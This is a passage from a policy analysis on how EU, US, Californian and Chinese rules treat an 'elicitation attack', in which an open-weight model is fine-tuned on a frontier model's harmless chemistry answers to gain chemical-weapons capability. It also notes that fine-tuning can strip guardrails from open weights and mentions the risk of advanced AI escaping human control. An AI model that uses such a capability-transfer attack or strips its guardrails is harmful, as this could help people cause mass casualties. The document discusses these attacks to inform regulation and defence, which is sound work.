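The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of most open-source models from some of its duties. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure, even if the models are open-source.

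The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta says it trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Llama 3.3 70B, which gained the most in the January study, therefore falls below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it.

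The 10²⁵ threshold may rise. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice warn, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, that hundreds of models could soon exceed it. They want the duties to apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models, which they expect to involve 5 to 15 companies. That would spare many small developers needless paperwork. But an elicitation attack works on a model behind the frontier, so the narrower rule could exclude the models an attacker would use.

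Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Several of the code's other provisions are relevant to an elicitation attack.

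| Provision of the code | Relevance to an elicitation attack |
|---|---|
| Developers leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment | The margin could allow for better training answers from later frontier models |
| Safety measures are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model | Current methods may not achieve this for open weights |
| Developers update their risk report if further training materially changes what the model can do | An update doesn't alter copies that people have already downloaded |
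| Developers may open access in stages, for example by holding back the weights at first | A delay gives time to repeat tests with newer frontier models |

As written, these provisions are quite demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and ordering recalls. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of a fine can deter a careless release. After a release, a recall can stop the company from distributing the model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

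### Rules in the United States and China

In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable American federal framework for open-weight models. President Trump had cancelled President Biden's reporting requirements for advanced AI, and the federal guidelines on managing AI risks were voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary too. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. They include Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, all of which have released open-weight models. Amazon, whose Ergo is the leading American open-weight model, is not one of the six.

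California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack could meet that definition and still be far less severe than what Anthropic means by "catastrophic". New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

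These state laws mainly require openness about risk. They don't set a level of danger above which a company may not publish weights.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. If the draft becomes final, the developer of a powerful Chinese model may need a licence before publishing its weights abroad. Officials could then ask about safety, though the draft doesn't appear to set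 a safety test.

### Risk from two companies' models

None of these rules clearly covers an elicitation attack, though European law comes closest. The code of practice lists a model's access to other AI models, the developer's release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails as possible sources of risk, and the list is not exhaustive. Developers following the code must also review research literature, which now includes the January study. A company could therefore assess the attack under the existing code, and the Commission could reasonably ask a company that hadn't done so to explain why.

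But the code mentions other AI models as tools that a model can use, which is different from training one model on another's answers. Under the code, each company also reports on the risks from its own model. The frontier developer could truthfully report that its model's answers were harmless, and the open-weight developer could report that its model passed every test on the day of release. Both reports could still leave out the risk from training the open-weight model on the frontier model's answers.

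California's Act has a similar problem. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. A court might or might not decide that thousands of harmless chemistry answers were a material contribution. The published accounts of the American accord and the Chinese draft don't mention this problem.

The attacker would be breaking the law in any country that has carried out its duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no company has a clear duty to look for the danger beforehand. Frontier developers are better placed to do so than open-weight developers, because they know when a stronger model is about to appear. Before each major release, a regulator could require them to train a leading open-weight model on the new model's harmless answers and confidentially report the gain in chemical weapons capability. This would give defenders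 a schedule for reassessing the attack, which Kaunismaa and colleagues say they should do frequently. It would also spare small open-weight developers having to predict what their larger competitors will release.

### The dispute over open weights

Open weights have substantial benefits. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that they bring more people and organisations into AI research, including those with few resources. NTIA also found that they reduce a few large companies' control of the market and let people use a model without sharing data with others. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. The January study also depended on open weights, because outsiders can't freely modify a closed model to see how dangerous it becomes.

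The defences described earlier make independence from AI companies more valuable. When Anthropic routed most chemistry questions to a weaker model, chemists who relied on its best model had no say in the decision. A laboratory with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to prove its identity, reveal unpublished work or worry that a company will withdraw the service.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite rapid growth in open AI projects and large estimated gains from open-source software in general, but acknowledge that specific evidence on the economic effects of advanced open-weight models is limited.

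Even the people most worried about AI disagree about how to weigh the risks and benefits of open-weight models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on weapons-related capabilities, gives most weight to the possibility that far more powerful AI systems will escape human control. It argues that, other things being equal, open-weight models reduce this larger risk by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. On that view, some added danger from weapons could be worth accepting. The argument depends on how much safety research needs the newest open weights, and older or smaller models may be enough for much of it.

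The main argument for limiting open release is that a mistaken release cannot be undone and affects people who had no part in the decision. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiered release, in which developers publish the weights of more capable models only after showing that the risks are manageable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also favours tiers, and suggests that AI safety institutes work with expert bodies such as the scientific advisory board of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. That would help especially with chemistry, since most developers' published tests concentrate on biology.

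Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that limits on open-weight models can be enforced, though critics often say they can't. It says that most users get models from hosting sites or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach the companies that provide these services. It accepts that foreign companies and data centres are harder to reach, and calls for cooperation with China.

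A ban on hosting a dangerous model would probably keep it away from most companies and casual users. It would be less effective against the person in the January study's scenario, who already intends to commit a serious crime and needs only one copy. The law can do more by preventing a model's first publication than by removing copies afterwards, and much of that prevention depends on China, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

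The case for limits is therefore convincing for only a few releases. Most open-weight models are no more capable than several that people can already download, so restricting them would greatly hinder researchers and small companies and add little safety. A limit makes sense when a modified copy gives beginners substantial help with a weapon that could kill many people and no existing open-weight model does the same. The January study doesn't show that any model meets these conditions for chemical weapons.

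Holding back the weights for a while is a reasonable compromise for a model close to the limit. The developer can meanwhile offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it and repeat the worst-case test when a stronger frontier model appears. A delay of several months would allow much better testing, but open-weight developers are only months behind the frontier and competing with one another, so a competitor might publish something stronger in that time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later.
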